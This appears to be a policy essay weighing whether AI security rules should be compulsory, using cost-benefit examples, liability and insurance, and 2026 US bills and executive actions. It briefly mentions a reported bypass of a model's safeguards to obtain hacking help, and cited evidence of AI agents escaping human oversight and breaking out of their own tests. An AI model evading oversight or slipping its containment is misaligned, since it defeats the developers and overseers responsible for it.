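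The Pentagon's argument for leaving out the cost of controls doesn't apply to an AI programme. Most companies have never had a duty to test a model against hostile inputs or keep records of where its training data came from, so a new rule would create these costs. An estimate should give separate figures for the controls, the evidence and the assessor. Legislators could then see, for instance, that replacing assessors with self-declaration saves only the assessors' fees and perhaps part of the cost of evidence.

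### How far this evidence applies to AI

The older evidence applies best to the parts of AI security that are ordinary computer security. A server that stores model weights needs access limits, updates and monitoring, just like a server that stores card numbers. There is no obvious reason why AI companies would be better than shops at maintaining these protections between assessments.

The comparison with payment card security applies less well to theft itself. Thieves make money from stolen card numbers by using them, so banks notice the fraud and trace it to the shop or processor where the cards had all been used. The processor Heartland began looking for intruders after Visa and Mastercard told it about suspicious activity. Once banks detect the fraud, they can cancel the cards. But someone who steals a model's weights can run them in private for years, and the developer can't cancel them.

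Poisoning could be even harder to notice, because a hospital would probably mistake a poisoned tumour detector's misses for ordinary errors. A fall in reported attacks could therefore mean that a programme is working or that companies have stopped looking for attacks. The hospital studies had this problem too, but patient records at least belong to someone who may complain.

There are also too few frontier developers for statistics to help much in judging whether a rule works. Suppose there are five, and each has a 10% chance of losing its weights in any year. The expected number of thefts over ten years is five. Even if a new rule did nothing, there would be about a one in nine chance of two or fewer thefts in the next ten years, which would look like success. This also assumes that somebody discovers every theft.

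High-risk systems are more promising because there are thousands of them. A regulator could measure how well they resist test attacks instead of waiting for real ones. It could also create the comparison group that Cyber Essentials lacks by phasing in the rule at random. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it picks 400 vendors, applies the rule to half of them a year early, and hires the same testers to attack all 400 systems. If the testers succeed against 80 of the 200 systems outside the rule and only 50 of the 200 under it, chance alone would produce a gap that large in far fewer than one in a hundred trials. The vendors shouldn't know the date of the test or which attacks the testers will use, or they could prepare only for the test.

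## Should compliance be compulsory?

Legislators have to decide whether to make AI security rules compulsory without knowing how well the rules work. Companies already have some reasons to protect their systems, since they can lose money and customers after an attack. A legal duty to comply makes sense only if those reasons are too weak and no milder measure would be enough.

### A measure that pays for society but not for the firm

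Suppose a firm that sells an AI system could buy a security measure for $300,000 a year, which would cut the yearly chance of a successful attack by five percentage points. An attack would cost the firm $2 million and other people $8 million. (All the figures are invented.)

firm's yearly gain: 0.05 × $2 million = $100,000

society's yearly gain, including the firm's: 0.05 × $10 million = $500,000

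The firm would pay $300,000 to save $100,000, so it declines, although society as a whole would gain $200,000 a year. Economists call the $8 million an externality, a cost that one party's decision imposes on others. This can happen even when everyone at the firm is careful and honest.

The same arithmetic shows when a mandate would be a mistake. The measure is worth its cost to society if it cuts the risk by at least 3 points, and to the firm if it cuts the risk by at least 15. A mandate is useful when the reduction falls between those two figures. Below 3 points it wastes money, and above 15 the firm would buy the measure anyway. Legislators rarely know which range a measure falls in, because hardly anyone has measured how much a given control reduces attacks on AI.

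### Hidden quality, competition and shared models

A hospital choosing between two tumour detectors can compare prices and ask for accuracy figures. It can't see whether either vendor checks its training data for tampering, and both will say they take security seriously. A vendor that spends more on security therefore has trouble charging more for it. Gekker and colleagues cite a 2025 World Economic Forum publication in which only 37% of organisations reported having a process for evaluating the security of AI tools before using them. A mandate with real checks would give the other 63% a minimum level of security they could rely on, though a trustworthy voluntary label might do that too.

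A careful firm can also lose customers to less careful rivals. If the firm in the example has 1,000 customers, it has to charge each of them $300 more a year to pay for the measure, and a rival that skips the measure can charge less. If the law requires both firms to buy it, neither loses customers to the other because of it. Firms can also face pressure to release products quickly. Lau and colleagues describe a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule.

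Rival companies could agree among themselves to be careful, but they would risk being sued under antitrust law. After Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to slow their development of AI, four paying subscribers sued them, along with Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had coordinated in breach of antitrust law. If a statute required the same precautions of every company, they wouldn't need such an agreement.

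Shared models make the problem worse. Suppose 200 products run on one developer's model, and a $1 million check for backdoors would save each product's maker an average of $20,000 a year. Together the makers would save $4 million a year, but none would pay for the whole check, and each would prefer to let the others pay. Requiring the developer to do the check solves this and costs far less than making 200 companies examine the same model separately.

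### Objections to a mandate

Rules go out of date. The NSA and its partners advised developers to outnumber poisoned data with clean data, and experiments undermined that advice within five months. If the advice had been law, companies would have had to keep paying for a defence that barely works. But the same document's advice on signatures and access limits is still sound. A legislature can put the lasting duty in the statute and let a regulator revise the details. This depends on the regulator making revisions on time, which it may not do, as the delay to the EU's standards shows.

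Good practice is also unsettled. RAND's specialists disagreed deeply about what would stop a determined state, though much less about the basic measures. Their disagreement is a good reason not to mandate the contested measures, but it is only a weak argument against mandating the basic ones. *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026), a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that long-standing practices could have prevented or limited the Hugging Face break-in, naming monitoring and stronger sandboxing (running software in an enclosure it can't reach out of). Where nobody knows the best defence, a rule can require companies to test their systems and report the results, but let them choose their defences.

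Compulsory compliance would burden small firms most, relative to their size. A $300,000 measure takes 15% of the revenue of a firm that earns $2 million, and 0.03% of the revenue of one that earns $1 billion. If small vendors leave the market, customers will depend on fewer models, so each shared weakness will affect more of them. It would be better to lower the cost for small firms than to exempt them, because a small vendor's tumour detector can harm as many patients as a large vendor's. Help could include grants, free testing tools, and lighter paperwork for firms with only one system.

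Compulsory compliance may lead companies to aim at the checklist instead of at security, as some hospitals appear to have done when they bought security technology mainly for show. An engineer who spends a week collecting screenshots for an assessor can't spend that week fixing weaknesses. Voluntary schemes have the same problem, because companies want the certificate. Nothing fully solves it, but assessors can reduce it by testing whether defences work, for example by trying to smuggle out a dummy file of weights. Such tests take more time and skill than reading documents, so they are easier to run on a few hundred organisations than on a hundred thousand, which is an argument for a narrow mandate.

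The last objection is that rules in different jurisdictions conflict. Often one rule is just stricter than the other, and a company can meet both by following the stricter one. For example, a report filed within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline. The rules would conflict if one country required a company to keep its users' prompts for five years and another required it to delete them after one year. Duplication is probably a more common problem, with two assessors charging to examine the same controls. Governments can fix that by accepting each other's assessments.

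In the US, Congress could also override the states. A June draft called the Great American AI Act would have banned states from regulating AI model development for three years, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A single national rule is cheaper to follow, but if Congress wrote a weak one and didn't revise it, no state could pass a stronger one.

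### Liability, insurance, purchasing and disclosure

The main alternatives to a mandate are meant to change the costs and benefits a firm weighs while leaving the decision to the firm. The table applies four of them to the firm that declined the $300,000 measure.

| Alternative | The firm buys the measure if | Who looks at its security before an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | It expects to pay at least half of other people's losses | Usually nobody |
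| Insurance | The insurer cuts its premium by at least $300,000 a year | The insurer |
| Purchasing conditions | Customers pay at least $200,000 a year more for a secure product | The customer, or an assessor it trusts |
| Disclosure | It would otherwise lose at least $200,000 a year in profit | Anyone who reads what it publishes |

For liability to make the measure worth $300,000 to the firm, the firm would have to pay half of the $8 million, which would bring its own loss to $6 million (0.05 × $6 million = $300,000). The advantage of liability is that nobody has to write a list of controls, and the firm, which knows its own system, can choose the cheapest way to protect it. But if victims could trace only three attacks in ten to the firm, its expected loss per attack would be $4.4 million even if it owed the full $8 million for each traced attack, and the measure would be worth only $220,000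 to it. If the firm had only $5 million in assets, it could not lose more than that, so it would decline the measure even if every victim won in court.

Liability can still strengthen other rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework under which a government centre would have to evaluate frontier models but couldn't block their release. The paper treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket protection from lawsuits, as the framework's backstop.

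Insurers have a reason to check a firm's security in advance. An insurer that covered all $10 million would save an average of $500,000 a year if the firm bought the measure, so it could offer a discount large enough to persuade the firm to buy it. But a firm that nobody can sue has no reason to insure against other people's losses. An insurer that covered only the firm's own $2 million would save $100,000 a year, too little to fund that discount. Insurance therefore can't replace liability, because it depends on it. Insurers also set prices from past claims, and few attacks on AI are known. A flaw in a shared model could also produce thousands of claims in the same week, which gives insurers a reason to exclude such events or cap what they pay.

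Purchasing conditions work when the likely victim is a large customer. If one customer would bear $4 million of the damage, the measure is worth $200,000 a year to that customer, which is just enough to persuade the firm to adopt it. If the $8 million were spread over 8,000 customers at $1,000 each, the measure would be worth $50 a year to each, and few would read a security report to save that much. People who are not customers but are harmed by the attack have no contract through which to demand protection.

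Disclosure is cheap, and a duty to publish goes out of date more slowly than a list of controls. It helps buyers who can understand what is published and switch suppliers. Its record in ordinary security is modest. The best-known study estimated that breach-notification laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. When Anthropic publishes that its protections aren't designed to stop sophisticated insiders, a business customer can switch to another supplier, but someone who might later be attacked with a stolen model can't act on the information.

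A government could also subsidise security measures. Gekker and colleagues want public investment in measures that individual companies can't justify commercially. A grant of $200,000 a year would be enough for the firm in the example, but some grants would go to firms that would have bought the measure anyway.

All of these work worst when the victims are strangers and the attack is hard to trace. Stealing a frontier model's weights and attacking a social network's content filter both fit that description. Tricking a shop's chatbot into giving discounts doesn't, because the shop itself loses the money.

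### Security and AI safety in general

Much of the American debate in 2026 has been about AI safety in a wider sense, including whether a frontier model might help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control. A security compliance programme deals only with protecting AI systems from attack. The subjects overlap, because someone who steals a model also gets its dangerous abilities, and security controls against intruders can also help contain an AI agent. But a person can consistently want the law to protect model weights and oppose requiring government approval for new models, or the reverse.

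On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the Senate, asking Congress to let the government set enforceable safety standards, to make independent audits compulsory, and to leave states free to go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories argue that companies can't be trusted to set their own rules. That argument also applies to security, where a developer that writes its own plan can promise very little. But the evidence they cite, of agents that escaped human oversight, supports rules on containment and monitoring and is of little help in deciding how a vendor should protect a tumour detector's training data.

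The EFF wants lawmakers to concentrate on "immediate, demonstrated risks" and to build on existing security practice. In November, McKinney and Python (2026) added in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* that developers did not detect most of the recent break-ins by their own systems until long afterwards, because they monitored their tests poorly. Rules about demonstrated risks are easier to write and check than rules about catastrophe, but a law based only on past incidents might leave out weight theft and poisoning, which have few confirmed cases.

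*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, argues that the law should start by requiring transparency rather than detailed rules, because AI changes faster than such rules can. Transparency would still be compulsory, so AEI and the coalition disagree about what the law should require. The speed of change is also a stronger argument against some detailed rules than others. Tests for whether a model can design a virus may need rewriting every few months, but a rule that two people must approve access to the model's weights probably won't.

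Industry has no single position. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the Great American AI Act draft in June. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

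Developers have two reasonable objections to compulsory audits. Every auditor is another person who could leak a secret or lose a password, and there may not be enough good auditors. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* acknowledges that no private market for this work exists yet, and proposes that the government do the audits first and gradually hand them over to approved firms. The Institute for Security and Technology says that with roughly five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry. California has started on the private route, with laws signed in September on certifying AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. Leaks remain a risk under either approach, but requiring auditors to read secret documents on the developer's premises reduces it.

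### The White House's voluntary approach

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, expressly rules out compulsory licensing. It asks developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, according to *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), written by the sponsors of the Great American AI Act draft. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order also tells agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how well models can hack, and to set up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

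Companies will join a voluntary review only if they gain something from it, and Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports doubts about what they would gain. Companies that expect a bad result have the least reason to volunteer.

Ten days after the order, the government used compulsion anyway. According to Mills, someone had reported a way to bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and get help with hacking. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it would need an export licence to share either model with foreigners, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

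This episode supports having a standing programme, because the government improvised with a law meant for exports and Anthropic had no published security standard to meet beforehand. LawAI, a legal research group, similarly called for a federal framework that is transparent, legally sound and democratically legitimate, though it thought the draft Great American AI Act overrode too much state law to pass as written. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let a developer challenge an emergency order at a quick hearing where the government had to justify it, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

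Lau and colleagues report that the heads of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI) joined Trump in signing an accord on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The accord covers most parts of a compliance programme, but it is voluntary, so a company that breaks it risks mainly embarrassment and the government's displeasure. That displeasure may matter a lot after the events of June. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that the White House's SI Force had since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire their auditors.

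### Bills in Congress

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 18 September. According to Mills, it would make developers of the most powerful models give the NSA full access before release. The NSA would examine whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This review covers what people could do with the model, so a developer could pass it and still keep the weights on a badly protected server.

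An earlier bill deals much more directly with AI security but requires less of companies, because it places the duty on the NSA rather than on developers. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would direct the NSA to write a "playbook" for defending American AI against foreign adversaries, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025). ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems* reports that Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a version in the Senate. The playbook would cover model weights, insiders, network access and counter-espionage, according to PYMNTS, and the NSA would have 180 days to report to Congress on it. A later mandate would still need a document like this to refer to.

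In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models and override state laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month, the two lead negotiators, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, said the talks had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) noted that Trump remained opposed to regulation.

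Activity picked up again after the election. Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills on frontier AI as of 4 December:

- The SAFE AI Act, from two House Democrats and a Republican, is still a discussion draft. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).
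- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.
- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive of the three. It doesn't override stronger state laws, although the July version would have overridden many.

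All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and give the government power to block dangerous models. How much the evaluations achieved would depend on the regulator's staff. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about the framework it examined, in which a developer could release its model if the evaluators missed their deadline. Under that framework, having too few evaluators could delay a model's release without ensuring that it was reviewed.

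Little of this Congress is left, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next one. The states' experience suggests that a modest bill might survive. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that matched what the industry was already doing became law. A federal law of that kind would change little at the most careful developers, but it would stop others from undercutting them.

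### How specialists ranked security standards

After their interviews, Gekker and colleagues held a workshop where 14 experts from industry, government and civil society refined a list of priorities for the field and rated the importance of each. Seven other specialists rated how difficult each priority would be. The researchers combined the average importance rating, the difficulty and the amount of work already under way into a cost-effectiveness score, where "cost" means effort and coordination as well as money.

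| Priority | Rank for importance | Rank for cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | 1 | Outside the top ten |
| An open hub of security tools and guidance | Outside the top ten | 1 |
| Sharing information about threats and incidents | 2 | 6 |
| Protocols for assessing and auditing companies and systems | 7 | Outside the top ten |
| Technical security standards | Outside the top ten | 7 |

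The specialists seem to have considered standards fairly easy to make progress on but less important than several other things, and audits more important but harder. A programme needs both, because auditors need a standard to audit against. The tool hub's high rank is encouraging for small firms, which would gain most from free help.

The ranking was about which work to do first, so it doesn't settle whether standards should be compulsory. Only 14 people did the scoring, and the gap between seventh and eleventh place could easily be due to who took part. Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers, also helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND had independent reviewers check whether this biased the results, and standards didn't rank especially high, which is mildly reassuring.

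### Comiter's middle course

Comiter would keep compliance optional outside government and high-risk uses so as not to disrupt innovation. Cost is a better reason to limit the requirement. If the $300,000 measure cuts risk by five percentage points, it is worth its price to society only when an attack would do at least $6 million of damage. For many AI systems the damage would be smaller, so a universal mandate would waste money even if it didn't disrupt innovation.

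A regulator should also consider who would bear the damage from a successful attack, not just how large it would be. An insurer that stands to lose $60 million of its own money from doctored claims already has a strong reason to buy protection. The case for compulsion is strongest when most of the damage falls on outsiders. Comiter's examples meet this condition, because an attack on a content filter or a self-driving car would mostly hurt people who never chose the supplier.

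His line between compulsory and optional compliance also has to account for shared models. A developer whose general-purpose model has no high-risk use of its own could stay in the optional group while a hospital, a bank and a power company all build on that model. The developer should have to do the checks that only it can do, such as looking for poisoned data in the original training set. Frontier weights need a separate duty, because no list of uses will cover what a thief does with them.

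Where compliance is optional, buyers would still be unable to tell which products are secure. The law can help without forcing companies to join the programme, by requiring any company that claims to comply to let an assessor check and by penalising false claims. Honest companies could then charge for their security. A state could also offer a legal defence like Ohio's as a further reason to take part.

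Making compliance compulsory for all government systems has a drawback that Comiter himself raises in the Belfer Center report. Autocratic governments use AI to watch their populations, and attacks on those systems can protect people, much as the privacy tools Tor and VPNs do. A rule that covers every government system would protect the surveillance systems too. But leaving them weak on purpose is a poor remedy, because a blackmailer can exploit the same weakness as a dissident. It is better to object at the suitability test, when the government is deciding whether to have the system at all.

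Even within the compulsory group, rules can go out of date and some practices are still unsettled, so the duties shouldn't all start at once. A regulator could begin with access limits, signatures, inventories and monitoring, which specialists broadly agree on, and require companies to measure their systems' resistance to hostile inputs before it sets any pass mark. It also needs the power to move a use of AI between the optional and compulsory groups. For example, compliance might reasonably be optional this year for a model that summarises patients' notes for a doctor, but it should become compulsory once the hospital lets the model order drugs.
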